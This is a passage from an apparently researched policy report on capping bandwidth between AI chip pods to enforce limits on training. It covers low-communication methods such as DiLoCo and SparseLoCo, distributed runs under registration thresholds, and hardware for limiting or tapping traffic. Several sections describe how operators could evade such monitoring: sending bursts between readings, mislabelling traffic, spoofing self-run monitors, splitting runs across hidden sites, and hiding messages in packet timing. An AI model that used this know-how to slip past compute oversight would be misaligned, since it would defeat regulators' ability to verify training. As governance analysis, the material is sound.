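Standard training requires far more bandwidth than every other workload in the table. Low-communication training and efficient text inference differ only about tenfold, and their two rows refer to different models and chips. A single limit for all pods would probably be too strict for some and too loose for others. Sarbakysh and Moskvin therefore recommend adjusting the limit to the number of requests and the type of content on each cluster. A regulator would then depend on the operator for information about both.

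### What the test leaves open

The test ran small models on four GPUs, far below the scale of a frontier data centre. Production systems spread a model over dozens of GPUs and use several kinds of parallelism at once. The test did not cover KV cache reuse or scientific computing such as weather simulation. It also left out reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference, and methods that train only a small part of a model's parameters. Either could produce much less traffic than ordinary training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say they are fairly confident in their conclusions but less so in the details.

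The monitoring program took a reading only every 15 seconds. Exchanging a set of gradients takes milliseconds, so the graphs show averages of many short bursts. An evader who knew the schedule could send data between readings without triggering the first alarm. Measuring the speed every millisecond would be difficult, but the second alarm largely avoids the problem because it counts all the bytes sent, including those sent between readings. A hard limit slows the data whether or not anyone is measuring.

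*SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a working cluster for language-model development, ran into the same difficulty on a larger scale. Its once-a-minute readings smoothed out bursts shorter than a second. Its switch counters also combined the traffic of every job in a pod, so the researchers could not tell how much came from each job. They would not need to separate the jobs to enforce a single limit on the whole pod. But if the regulator allows more traffic for images than for text, an operator could get around the text limit by counting text traffic as image traffic.

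The prototype's most serious weakness is that the inspected company runs the monitoring software on its own machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". Their protocol relies on the company to vouch that the software covers every link between servers and that nobody has altered the readings. The prototype watched only the main Ethernet adapter and the connections inside each server, so it would have missed a second network cable. They relaxed the security requirements so that companies could easily adopt the method to build confidence within a single country, but they say the prototype is not viable for production. An average developer could hide violations easily, and a state even more easily. For stronger guarantees, they suggest security hardware that confirms the readings cryptographically.

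### How feasible are such limits?

Published ratings of the technical readiness of these limits vary widely, mainly because they refer to different versions. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts 20 mechanisms by readiness. He rates bandwidth limits built into chips as "speculative", his lowest category, meaning that nobody has described a clear way to build them. He rates external limits on cluster size as "near-term", meaning that they need engineering work but no fundamental research. Where his sources disagreed, he took the more cautious view.

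In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) also distinguish limits outside the chips from limits inside them. Data centres could install slow cables or separate their pods fairly quickly, but these measures depend on the honesty of each site's operator and on continuing inspections. Limits inside the chips would be harder to remove, but they would take several years to develop and require manufacturers to cooperate.

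| Source | Version | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ansari | Built into chips | Speculative |
| Ansari | External limit on cluster size | Near-term |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Fixed set in general | Medium ease, medium resistance to tampering |
| Scher and Thiergart | Network equipment with inspections | High feasibility, under two years |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Software on existing servers | A few person-weeks, easy to falsify |

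The versions that are quickest to introduce are also the easiest to defeat. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype, which came three months after Ansari's ratings, supports his view that external limits need no new science, but it doesn't make limits inside chips any less speculative.

Ansari also writes that the literature lacks quantitative analysis of which bandwidth thresholds would block frontier training and still permit legitimate high-performance computing. This is too harsh about inference, because Scher and Thiergart had published their calculation in 2024. He appears to be right about scientific computing, which often needs fast links between many machines. A climate simulation could need the kind of traffic that the limit is meant to block, and none of the proposals includes a calculation of how a data centre that runs both AI and scientific workloads would operate.

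A high feasibility rating means only that engineers could build the limit, which may still stop working as training methods change. Al Ramiah and colleagues call the long-term usefulness of fixed sets "increasingly questionable" because developers are learning to train with less communication and can split a large job into smaller ones that each stay within the limit. They would use such limits only alongside mechanisms that track or cap the total amount of computing.

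## Do training methods that communicate less defeat the limits?

Training methods that communicate less defeat the looser limits, but not yet the strictest one. With the best methods so far, a developer could probably keep training under the 1 GB/s limit that the US government suggested in 2023. The 125 KB/s limit that Scher and Thiergart proposed would still make a large pre-training run several hundred times slower. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and later stages are easier to spread over slow links.

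All of these methods change the training algorithm. The lower bound on communication described earlier applies to a fixed calculation, so it does not rule them out.

### How DiLoCo works

Most of the methods build on DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. One round has five steps:

1. Several groups of chips start with identical copies of the model.
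2. Each group trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data, using an ordinary training algorithm.
3. Each group subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with.
4. The groups average these differences.
5. A second algorithm treats the average as a gradient and uses it to update the starting parameters. All groups continue from the result.

If there are M groups, θ stands for the starting parameters and θₘ for the parameters of group m after H steps, the average difference is:

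Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ − θₘ)

Subtracting Δ from θ would give the average of the M models. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2023 work produced much better models by adding momentum, which carries part of the earlier updates into each new one.

Each parameter has one difference, so each exchange is as large as in ordinary data parallelism. But exchanges happen only once every H steps, which reduces the average data rate from bC/(6T) to bC/(6TH). With the 500 local steps used in the earlier experiment, the rate for the Llama pod of 128 H100s would fall from 130 GB/s to 0.26 GB/s.

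All the data have to move at once, which the average doesn't show. Under a limit of 1 GB/s, the Llama pod would train for 52 minutes and then spend 13.5 minutes exchanging 812 GB. If the chips sat idle during the exchange, training would take about a quarter longer, compared with about 130 times as long under ordinary data parallelism.

### Streaming, overlap and compression

Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, removes most of this waiting. It divides the parameters into fragments and exchanges them at different times. In the version that Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested, each group sends one of 24 fragments at every step, in rotation. The groups keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the result two steps later. This spreads the traffic almost evenly over time but doesn't reduce the total. The drawback is that updates are slightly out of date when they arrive. *Factored Gossip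 DiLoCo* still describes DiLoCo's exchanges as heavy on bandwidth. Its method lets the groups agree only approximately so that more of the exchange can overlap with computing.

A developer can compress each exchange by sending each number with fewer bits, or by sending only the largest numbers. Both make the update less accurate, so each group keeps a record of what it left out and adds it to the next update. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) combines these ideas with DiLoCo in a method called SparseLoCo.

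In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. Each site sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 differences, with 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This takes 896 bits, a 146-fold reduction from the 131,072 needed to send every difference at 32 bits. Positions take up most of the remaining data, and a perfect code would shorten each from 12 bits to about 7.4, reducing the total by only another third.

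The sites exchanged updates every 30 steps, and each sent about 4,400 times less data than if it had sent 32-bit gradients at every step. The Llama example uses 16-bit gradients, so the reduction there would be about 2,200-fold, cutting the pod's outgoing rate from 130 GB/s to about 60 MB/s.

That is far below 1 GB/s but about 480 times the 125 KB/s limit. When Scher and Thiergart chose that limit in 2024, they assumed a 10,000-fold reduction in communication. The Covenant run, a year and a half later, achieved a smaller reduction.

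The run's reported link speeds are hard to reconcile with its timings. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads, and say communication took an average of 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of computing. But each update is about 2 GB, and every site downloads updates from up to 19 others. Downloading 19 updates at 500 Mb/s would take about ten minutes. The figures would roughly fit if the limits applied to each of a site's eight GPUs. If the limits applied to the whole site, the chips would spend at most two thirds of their time computing, not the reported 94.5%.

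### Results from 2023 to 2026

The table compares the main results. The traffic figures for the two runs over the internet are calculated from the number of local steps and the compression, relative to 32-bit gradients.

| Method or run | Set-up | Traffic relative to data parallelism | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, 2023 | 150 million parameters, exchange every 500 steps | 1/500 | Small loss |
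| Streaming DiLoCo, 2025 | Exchange in fragments, 4 bits per number | About 1/100 | Little change from short overlaps |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion parameters, up to 14 sites | 1/400 | No matched run |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion parameters, up to 20 sites | 1/4,400 for uploads | No matched run |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | Up to 9 billion parameters, 8 groups | About 1/240 in a simulation | Matches data parallelism |

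In Decoupled DiLoCo, Google DeepMind's newest version, the groups no longer wait for each other. It also has the best evidence on quality, because the researchers trained the same models with ordinary data parallelism for comparison. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8% on text tests and 58.8% on image tests, compared with 70.1% and 58.7% for ordinary training. Mixture-of-experts models gave similar results.

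*Decoupled DiLoCo*, a blog post by Douillard (2026), also describes training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s (0.25 to 0.6 GB/s), which is less than the limit suggested in 2023. The run was more than 20 times faster than conventional training would have been at these speeds.

Covenant-72B is a much larger model, but the comparison is weaker. It beat Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model that was trained on almost twice as many tokens, on two of seven tests and did worse on the other five. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in their data and training recipes. Better data since 2023 could have made up for a loss in performance from the slow links. Another model trained over the internet, the 40-billion-parameter Consilience, scored 24.2% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where guessing would score 25%.

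Using more groups generally lowers the model's quality, because its copies drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI calculates from a 2025 scaling study that going from one group to eight lowers performance as much as cutting the training computing by a factor of 1.5. A simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computing as a single cluster to reach the same performance. The estimate for eight groups doesn't necessarily contradict Google DeepMind's result with the same number, because a difference of that size could easily fail to show up in average test scores.

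Training with less communication has not always matched ordinary training. Douillard, Rush and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Acker and others in which a version of DiLoCo did worse even in pre-training. After fine-tuning, their own models scored lower than ordinarily trained ones on a hard knowledge test (18.6% against 21.4%) but higher on school mathematics (35.4% against 23.8%).

### How far from the frontier?

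*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) estimates that the Covenant run took 4.8 × 10²³ operations. By its figures, Llama 3.1 405B took about 80 times as many, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, about 140 times as many. The best matched comparison, Google DeepMind's 5-billion-parameter model, took roughly 3 × 10²² operations, or about 1/2,000 as many as GPT-5. Newer frontier models have probably widened the gap.

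Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used in training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, compared with five-fold for frontier models. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. But Epoch AI doubts that this growth can last, because the projects depend on volunteers and small companies for their chips, and it expects chip supply to be a bigger obstacle than bandwidth. The largest active network it found had about 1/300 of the computing power of the largest data centres. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have completed a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days.

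A shortage of volunteers is weak evidence about what a company that already owns the chips could do. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, which uses several clusters, from decentralised training, which relies on contributions from a community. An interconnect limit mainly concerns distributed training. A company with 128,000 chips in pods of 128 would have 1,000 groups, about 50 times as many as in the Covenant run. By Epoch AI's extrapolation, drift between the groups would cut the effective computing to about a quarter, which would still leave the company with the work of 250 pods. Nobody has tested DiLoCo with anything like 1,000 groups, so this estimate could be far off in either direction.

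Companies would have reason to improve these methods even without regulation and with unlimited bandwidth, because one failed chip can stop the whole cluster in ordinary training. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, or about one failure every 26 seconds across the cluster. Even with software that removes failed machines, the cluster did useful work only 58% of the time in ordinary training, compared with 88% when the chips were split into eight independent groups.

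### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, unlike pre-training, the model produces much of its own training data. It generates many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer updates the model to make the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, so the chips that do it need to send out only tokens.

Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralised training, did this with INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. More than 800 machines around the world generated attempts, while a separate group of chips updated the model. Epoch AI reports that inference used four times as much computing as training, or 80% of the total. The machines could use a slightly outdated version of the model. In such schemes, that version is often two to five updates behind, so the machines can keep generating attempts while the new parameters are being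 sent.

A bandwidth limit therefore affects only part of such a run. A single pod could do all the training over its fast internal links, and at INTELLECT-2's ratio, four more pods of the same size could generate the attempts. Together, the five pods could do five times the work of one without exchanging gradients. A larger run would need either a higher share of inference or several training pods, which would have to exchange gradients.

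The new parameters still have to reach the pods that write the attempts. At two bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model is 64 GB, which takes almost six days to send at 125 KB/s. But any strict limit needs an exception for loading models, and this traffic looks the same. To limit reinforcement learning, a regulator would have to restrict how often a pod may load new parameters as well as how fast.

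*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* focuses on pre-training but warns that agreements may later have to address inference or post-training. If developers shift more of their computing to those stages, a limit designed to stop the exchange of gradients will cover a smaller share of the work that makes models capable.

### Training only a few of the weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces traffic by training far fewer parameters. The developer freezes a large weight matrix and trains only two thin matrices, whose product is added to the frozen one. For a square matrix with 16,384 rows, the width of Llama 3.1 405B, two thin matrices with a shorter side of 16 together contain 512 times fewer numbers than the original, and the gradients shrink by the same factor.

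The data rate falls somewhat less, because the chips also finish each step faster. They save about a third of the work by not computing gradients for the fixed weights. The Llama pod would need about 0.4 GB/s instead of 130 GB/s. This would fit under the 1 GB/s limit without any local steps, but it is about 3,000 times the 125 KB/s limit. If local steps and compression reduced LoRA traffic as much as they reduce ordinary gradients, the data rate would come close to 125 KB/s. That is a guess based on arithmetic, and measuring LoRA traffic between pods would test it.

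LoRA needs a capable model to start from, so it doesn't help anyone pre-train a new one. It matters more if an agreement also restricts fine-tuning. For example, a treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues in 2025 would ban pre-training above 10²⁴ operations and fine-tuning above 10²³. The fine-tuning ban would be harder to enforce through bandwidth limits than the pre-training ban.

### Will the gap close?

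People who trust bandwidth limits emphasise that training still needs far more bandwidth than inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary data parallelism requires about 10¹¹ bytes per second per group of chips, while text inference requires about 10⁶. If the Covenant run's 2,200-fold reduction carried over to DeepSeek-R1, training would still need roughly 50 times as much bandwidth as inference.

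Larger models also widen the gap. By the formula derived earlier, bN/(3tT), ten times the parameters and training data make the gap about 3.4 times as wide for the same number of pods, because the critical batch size only triples.

Those who expect the gap to close point to how quickly the methods have improved. Rahman first assumed that developers could compress updates 16-fold, then raised the figure to 150-fold when the Covenant results appeared. Traffic between pipeline stages may shrink too. According to Epoch AI, Pluralis Research has made activations up to 100 times smaller while training an 8-billion-parameter model. Scher and Thiergart had assumed the same compression when they checked whether pipelining could get around their limit.

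A lot depends on how much quality a developer loses by exchanging updates less often. In Rahman's model, the loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of local steps. For a model with 250 billion parameters, going from 50 to 500 steps would lower efficiency from about 91% to 86%. If that is right, developers could close most of the remaining 50-fold gap with a modest loss of efficiency. Lidin and colleagues are more cautious, writing that INTELLECT-1's exchange every 100 steps, instead of every 30, comes with degraded performance. Rahman's formula rests on experiments with much smaller models, so a loss of 3 to 5 percentage points per tenfold reduction in exchanges is probably optimistic for frontier models.

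Bandwidth limits might also matter less even if decentralised projects never catch up with the frontier. Epoch AI expects these projects to stay behind, but not very far behind, as chips and algorithms improve. It concludes that they limit the scale of models that regulation can affect, at least when enforcement relies on training in large data centres. Kryś and colleagues worry that developers could split their computing to stay under legal thresholds, and that authorities would find it harder to detect a training run or shut it down.

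The case for the strict limit looks stronger for now. It applies to pods that inspectors already know about, and no published run comes close to training at 125 KB/s per pod. But the limit relies on slowing training by a factor of a few hundred, which better algorithms could reduce, and it can't go much lower without obstructing inference, so it would need regular review.

### Can chips with ordinary internet links go unmonitored?

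A regulator might also use bandwidth to decide which chips to ignore. If training needed fast links, a small group of chips with an ordinary internet connection would be harmless, and nobody would have to register it. The treaty proposal from 2025 partly followed this logic. According to *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), countries would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Machines in different places would count as one cluster if the bandwidth between them exceeded 25 Gb/s, or if they worked on a task together. MIRI chose 25 Gb/s because hardly any home or office has a connection that fast.

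Rahman, who works at MIRI, tested this idea with a simulation. He assumed that a well-funded developer spreads a run over many sites, each below the registration threshold, with connections of 100 Mb/s and delays of 100 milliseconds. His program combines the losses measured in published experiments, including those from rare exchanges, compression and drift between the groups. It searches for the cheapest set-up that reaches a given amount of computing within two years.

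He found that slow links make such training expensive but do not prevent it. The hardware would cost $1.6 million to pass 10²⁴ operations, $31 million to pass the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵, and $3.8 billion to pass the threshold of 10²⁶ in California's SB 53. At 10²⁵ operations, the hardware costs about three times as much as in a single cluster. The delay on the links makes no noticeable difference, because sending an update takes far longer than the delay.

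The largest run would produce a worse model than a run of that size normally would. Small sites have little memory, so the developer would have to train a fairly small model on too much data for its size. Rahman estimates that a run of 10²⁶ operations would produce a model no better than a well-balanced run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in one cluster.

His results for different link speeds are the most relevant to interconnect limits. The table shows the hardware cost for a run of 10²⁵ operations.

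| Link speed per site | Hardware cost |
|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | $12.9 million |
| 100 Mb/s | $30.7 million |
| 30 Mb/s | $118.6 million |
| 10 Mb/s | $2.79 billion |

Cutting the speed from 1 Gb/s to 100 Mb/s little more than doubles the cost, but a further cut to 10 Mb/s multiplies it by about 90. Scher and Thiergart's limit is 1 Mb/s, a tenth of the lowest speed in the table. Rahman's findings therefore show that ordinary internet speeds are not too slow for training, but they also suggest that a much stricter limit would be effective.

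Rahman lists bandwidth caps at computing sites among the measures that a determined developer could evade too easily. But his scenario involves secret sites, where no inspector can check the connection, whereas Scher and Thiergart's limit would apply to declared pods. Both views can be right, since a bandwidth limit works only to the extent that the regulator knows where the chips are.

The exact figures are uncertain. Rahman fitted the most important parts of his model to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 groups, then extrapolated to up to 250 times as many groups. He also assumed that the developer has enough fresh training data and that every site finishes on time. However, the Covenant run did better than he had assumed. He considers it a robust finding that such runs could pass the legal thresholds, but describes the numbers above 10²⁶ operations as substantially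 uncertain.

Developers also have a reason to avoid long training runs, because later runs with better chips, better algorithms and larger budgets normally soon overtake them. Rahman calculates, using a model from Epoch AI, that a run longer than about four and a half months is not worthwhile at today's rates of progress. If a treaty slowed progress as much as he assumes, that maximum would rise to about two years. The treaty would therefore make slow, distributed training more attractive, and a bandwidth limit would have to slow training further to deter it as much.

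MIRI responded to the simulation by adding a memory threshold to the treaty proposal instead of lowering the 25 Gb/s figure. Countries would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites, any of which might be exposed by inspectors or a whistleblower.

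## Can switches, adapters and cables be controlled separately from AI chips?

A regulator can limit the network in a data centre without modifying the AI chips if inspectors can visit the site and check its cables. Restricting who may buy network equipment is much less promising, because ordinary data centres use the same devices, Chinese companies make many of them, and even old equipment is fast enough to carry gradients between pods.

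AMD divides the network of an AI data centre into three layers: a front end that feeds data and requests to the accelerators, the scale-up network, and the scale-out network. It sells different hardware for each. A device that limits traffic on one layer has no effect on the other two, so a limit has to cover every layer that leads out of a pod.

### Network adapters and data processing units

A network adapter splits outgoing data into packets, adds a destination address to each, and sends them over the cable. A data processing unit (DPU) is an adapter with its own processors and memory. NVIDIA's *Networking Solutions* describes the company's BlueField-3 DPU as a 400 Gb/s device for networking, storage and security. AMD sells its Salina DPU, which has two 400 Gb/s ports and 64 GB of memory, to cloud providers for similar purposes.

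An adapter handles every packet a server sends through it, so it can count bytes, record addresses, slow the traffic, or block all but a list of permitted partners. These are established functions, and a university test laboratory in New Hampshire already had a test suite for hardware rate limiting in 2005 (UNH-IOL, 2005). The Thor Ultra, a current Broadcom adapter, can apply a separate rate limit to each port, to each share of the adapter that the server treats as a separate device, and to each connection between two programs (Broadcom, 2026). It can also discard traffic above a set rate.

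The harder problem is that the cloud company controls the DPU's settings. Cloud companies use DPUs partly to isolate customers from each other and from the company's own systems, and the company holds the administrator's password. Under an agreement on AI training, the company is the party under inspection, so the DPU's usual security protects the company instead of the inspector. A DPU that served an inspector would need firmware the company could not replace and a secret key for signing its byte counts.

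Amodo Design, an engineering firm, prototyped a limiter based on DPUs in 2026. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that it restricts bandwidth at the level of a tray, the removable unit of a rack that typically holds a few accelerators and their processors. They see Amodo's success as further support for interconnect limits, because it complements their measurements of how much traffic training and inference produce. The limiter also addresses a weakness of their software prototype, because someone who controls a server does not necessarily control its DPU.

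A limiter of this kind covers only the traffic that goes through the DPU. In NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, NVLink connects the trays directly, so the accelerators can still exchange data at full speed within the rack. The scale-out network may also have its own adapters. Cloud company CoreWeave's *What are the bandwidth limits per instance or public IP?* (2026) directs customers to a dedicated network such as InfiniBand for training on several servers, instead of the ordinary Ethernet path, which uses DPUs. Limiting only the DPUs in such a data centre would slow the Ethernet network but not the one used for training. The operator would also have to remove the InfiniBand adapters or fit limiters to them.

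*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a more ambitious use of the adapter. It would place a "guarantee processor", which checks that an accelerator follows agreed rules, directly on the path of the accelerator's data. The paper calls a modified adapter a promising way to do this, because the check would not require trust in the accelerator's internal workings. But every accelerator or server would need a modified adapter, and accelerators with other fast links would need more hardware to cover those links.

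### Packet switches and traffic shapers

A packet switch reads the address on each packet and forwards the packet through the matching port. It can count the traffic on every port, hold a port to a fixed speed, and block traffic between particular addresses. One switch serves many machines, so inspectors have fewer devices to check. But the operator can change the addresses, so a log of them doesn't prove which machines exchanged data. Inspectors would have to trace the cables from each port.

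Operators already collect much of the relevant information. Ansari notes that cloud providers record network layout and bandwidth use for billing and fraud detection. He also cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power consumption and network traffic. However, nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who try to disguise their work.

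Companies may also want to limit traffic to protect themselves. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that Anthropic's security measures include limits on outgoing bandwidth, which make it harder for a thief to copy a large model. These limits apply to traffic leaving a secure area and wouldn't necessarily slow traffic between pods, but they use the same kind of equipment.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* combines a rate limit with control over who communicates with whom. Each pod, such as a rack of 72 GPUs, would connect to the outside through a traffic shaper, a device that holds back packets to keep the average rate below a limit. Lucid suggests a limit of 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) in each direction, 1,000 times the limit that Scher and Thiergart proposed.

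Lucid relies on two other restrictions to make such a loose limit effective. A model with 60 trillion parameters, which Lucid puts at about ten times the size of today's frontier models, would need the memory of 36 to 71 pods during training, so the pods would have to exchange activations constantly. A router would also send each incoming request to a random pod, and the pods would have no other connection. In a group of 100 pods, a message meant for the pod holding the model's next layers would have a 1% chance of reaching it.

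Lucid estimates that training such a model would take at least 350 times as long. That number comes from an analysis the company generated with an AI model, and nobody has yet built or attacked the design. Lucid acknowledges that the limit would slow the training of smaller models much less. By its figures, a rack of this kind computes five to six times as fast as the pod of 128 H100s in the Llama example. With the 10,000-fold reduction in communication that Scher and Thiergart assumed, training Llama on such racks would need about 74 MB/s per rack, well within the limit. With the smaller reduction achieved in the Covenant run, the limit would slow training about threefold. Random routing would matter less in this case because every pod needs the same averaged update.

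Traffic shapers don't require the two sides to trust the same device. Lucid suggests that each side could supply its own and install them one after the other. The stricter device then sets the speed, so an operator who secretly disabled one would gain nothing.

### Plug-in optical modules and cables

Copper cables work at high speeds only over a few metres. For longer links, technicians plug optical modules into switches and adapters. A module converts electrical signals into light and incoming light back into electrical signals. It handles the raw stream of bits on one link, usually without reading packets or addresses, so it can't be used to identify which machines are communicating beyond the next device. Most modules can report the strength of the light, their temperature and some measure of errors.

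A slow module could enforce a speed limit. If a pod's only outside connection ends in a 10 Gb/s module, nothing beyond that module can receive data faster than that. This method is cheap, but a technician can replace a module in seconds, and the switch or adapter behind it may support much higher speeds. Seals or cameras would have to protect every socket, including the empty ones.

A passive copper cable contains no electronics that could count or restrict anything, so the useful way to control cables is to limit where they are installed. An inspector learns more by confirming that no fast cable leaves a pod than by reading a speed setting in the management software. But anyone with access can add a cable later, so inspectors would have to repeat the check or watch the racks continuously.

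### Optical circuit switches

An optical circuit switch redirects beams of light between fibres, often with tiny movable mirrors. If a mirror sends the light from fibre 3 to fibre 17, all the data on fibre 3 go there and nowhere else until the mirror moves. If the settings leave no path between two groups of accelerators, the groups cannot exchange any data through the switch, however fast their transmitters are.

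An optical circuit switch can't count data because it never converts the light into electrical signals. Its mirrors redirect the beam, with the bits still encoded in rapid changes of brightness. A packet switch, by contrast, receives each bit, stores the packet briefly, and reads its header. A simple sensor in an optical switch could measure the average brightness, but this would reveal little about the traffic, because Ethernet transmitters keep sending filler signals between packets, which makes an idle link look much the same as a busy one.

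For the same reason, the switch can only connect two pods at the full speed of their modules or leave them unconnected. This makes it better suited to enforcing a fixed set than a bandwidth limit. The control also doesn't become outdated when accelerators get faster, because a missing path blocks traffic as effectively at 1.6 Tb/s as at 100 Gb/s.

Google's pods of TPU accelerators can contain more than 9,000 chips, according to Cankaya (2026), *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. Copper links join the chips into cubes of 64, and optical circuit switches join the cubes. If inspectors locked the switches in a setting that joined no cubes, a pod of 9,216 chips would become 144 separate groups. The operator would not have to modify any chips, but each cube would still need an ordinary connection for requests and answers, with a limiter on it.

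Inspectors would also have to check the whole map of connections instead of just looking for forbidden pairs, because if pods A and C both have a path to pod B, B can pass data between them. The settings are easy to change, since the mirrors can move in a fraction of a second. An ordinary packet switch behind the optical one can also connect a single beam to hundreds of other machines.

### Network taps

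A network tap copies traffic without restricting it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin explain that a limiter needs only the amount and rate of communication, while a tap usually collects the content. Taps could therefore support more detailed rules. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that overall figures, such as the share of computing spent on training, cannot show whether an operator ran an approved model for a forbidden purpose.

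Handing over the content would expose customer data and trade secrets, so Cankaya proposes sending inspectors only hashes. A hash is a short number computed from data, and changing the data even slightly produces a different hash. The tap sends each hash to the inspectors with a timestamp and a signature, and the operator stores the original data. Later the inspectors pick hashes at random. The operator must feed the matching data into a sealed computer on the site, which can repeat the calculation and report whether it fits the declared use.

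Stock exchanges already rely on similar hardware. Cankaya cites the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse, which uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic in Frankfurt. Telecoms companies use taps for lawful interception. But foreign intelligence services don't usually work against these operators, and they might work against an AI treaty.

A tap captures traffic at its own level of the network, including traffic on its way to higher levels, but misses traffic that stays at lower levels. The table shows the tap positions Cankaya considers.

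| Position | What the tap can copy | What it misses | Cost relative to the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the data centre | Prompts, answers, instructions to the machines | Everything that stays inside | Under 0.01% |
| Storage network | Training data, model loads, saved copies of a model | Gradients and activations sent directly between accelerators | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Links between pods | Gradients, in random samples | Any training run that fits in one pod | About 0.2% |
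| Optical links inside a pod | Activations and other results passing between racks | Traffic within a copper-wired rack | Up to 1.5% |
| Copper links inside a rack | Exchanges between neighbouring accelerators | Traffic inside a package | No estimate |

The edge is the easiest place to start. Cankaya calculates that 256 GPUs writing answers at full capacity would produce about 385,000 tokens per second. OpenAI's streaming format wraps each token in roughly 250 bytes of text, so the traffic would be 0.77 Gb/s. A data centre with 200,000 GPUs would need about 600 Gb/s. Even if the real traffic were 100 times higher, the parts for the taps would cost $885,000, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre built from similar units.

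The wrapping also affects where a limiter can go. Without it, at two bytes per token, the same 256 GPUs would send less than 0.8 MB/s. Scher and Thiergart base their proposed limit on this compact form. A limiter that strict would have to sit between the accelerators and the servers that package the answers, because at the edge of the data centre it would block ordinary service.

A perfect tap at the edge would be enough in principle, because every instruction sent to the machines and every result they return has to pass through it. But an operator could hide messages in packet headers, packet timing or word choice. An "active warden" could remove many of these messages by rewriting headers and delaying packets. Researchers at Rice University built one on a programmable switch, but Cankaya expects a treaty to require a version with fixed circuits, which nobody has made.

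Cankaya estimates that about 100 bits per second might still leak through with such measures in place, and calls for tests on real traffic. At that rate, roughly 1 MB per day, smuggling out a copy of Llama 3.1 405B would take some 2,000 years, but the program code for a secret training run could be sent in within a day. The edge tap therefore needs to be combined with the other positions if a hidden run could use data already inside the building.

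*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) also places its tap at the link between the data centre and the outside world. Processors from both sides compute the hashes and compare the results, so that neither side has to trust the other. This requires more coordination than two limiters in series. If the results differ, someone has to determine whether the cause was cheating or a fault.

#### Sampling the training network

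Traffic between pods is far too heavy to copy in full. Cankaya puts the scale-out capacity for a group of 256 GPUs at 204.8 Tb/s, counting both directions. The proposal is to fit every link with an optical splitter that diverts 5% or 10% of the light, and to collect the diverted beams in an optical circuit switch. The switch connects one randomly chosen link at a time to a processor that can read and hash the data. An optical switch suits this task because it only has to select a beam, not read the data.

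A sample of 0.01% would produce about 20 Gb/s, which one processor could handle. Cankaya estimates that the equipment would cost $25,000 for each group of 256 GPUs, and a group itself costs about $12 million.

Such a small sample could still catch a conventional training run quickly. In the Llama example, each pod sends 812 GB of gradients per step. If the tap took complete pieces of 100 MB, each step would contain about 8,000 pieces, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection. After six steps, or less than 40 seconds, the tap would have a more than 99% chance of having caught at least one. This assumes that a single piece would reveal undeclared training and that the operator can't pass it off as something else. Low-communication training would take longer to catch because it would send far fewer pieces.

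The splitters also take light from the working link. Diverting 10% weakens the beam only slightly, but some links have no spare margin. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centres in which received power varied widely, and concludes that a loss of this size would measurably increase failures. Splitting works poorly on the cheaper type of fibre common on short links, and Google's TPU links are also difficult to split because they carry light in both directions through a single fibre. Amodo is investigating whether splitters work reliably at current data rates.

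Copper links are harder still to tap, because a splitter would have to receive and rebuild the electrical signal. A manufacturer could add a monitoring port to its switch chips or to retimers, small chips that refresh a signal along a cable. Current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds per hop. Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before anyone could manufacture either kind of tap. As copper-wired racks grow, more traffic travels over links that optical taps can't monitor. The problem is most serious for very large pods, because a developer could train a frontier model inside one of Google's 9,000-chip pods without sending gradients between pods.

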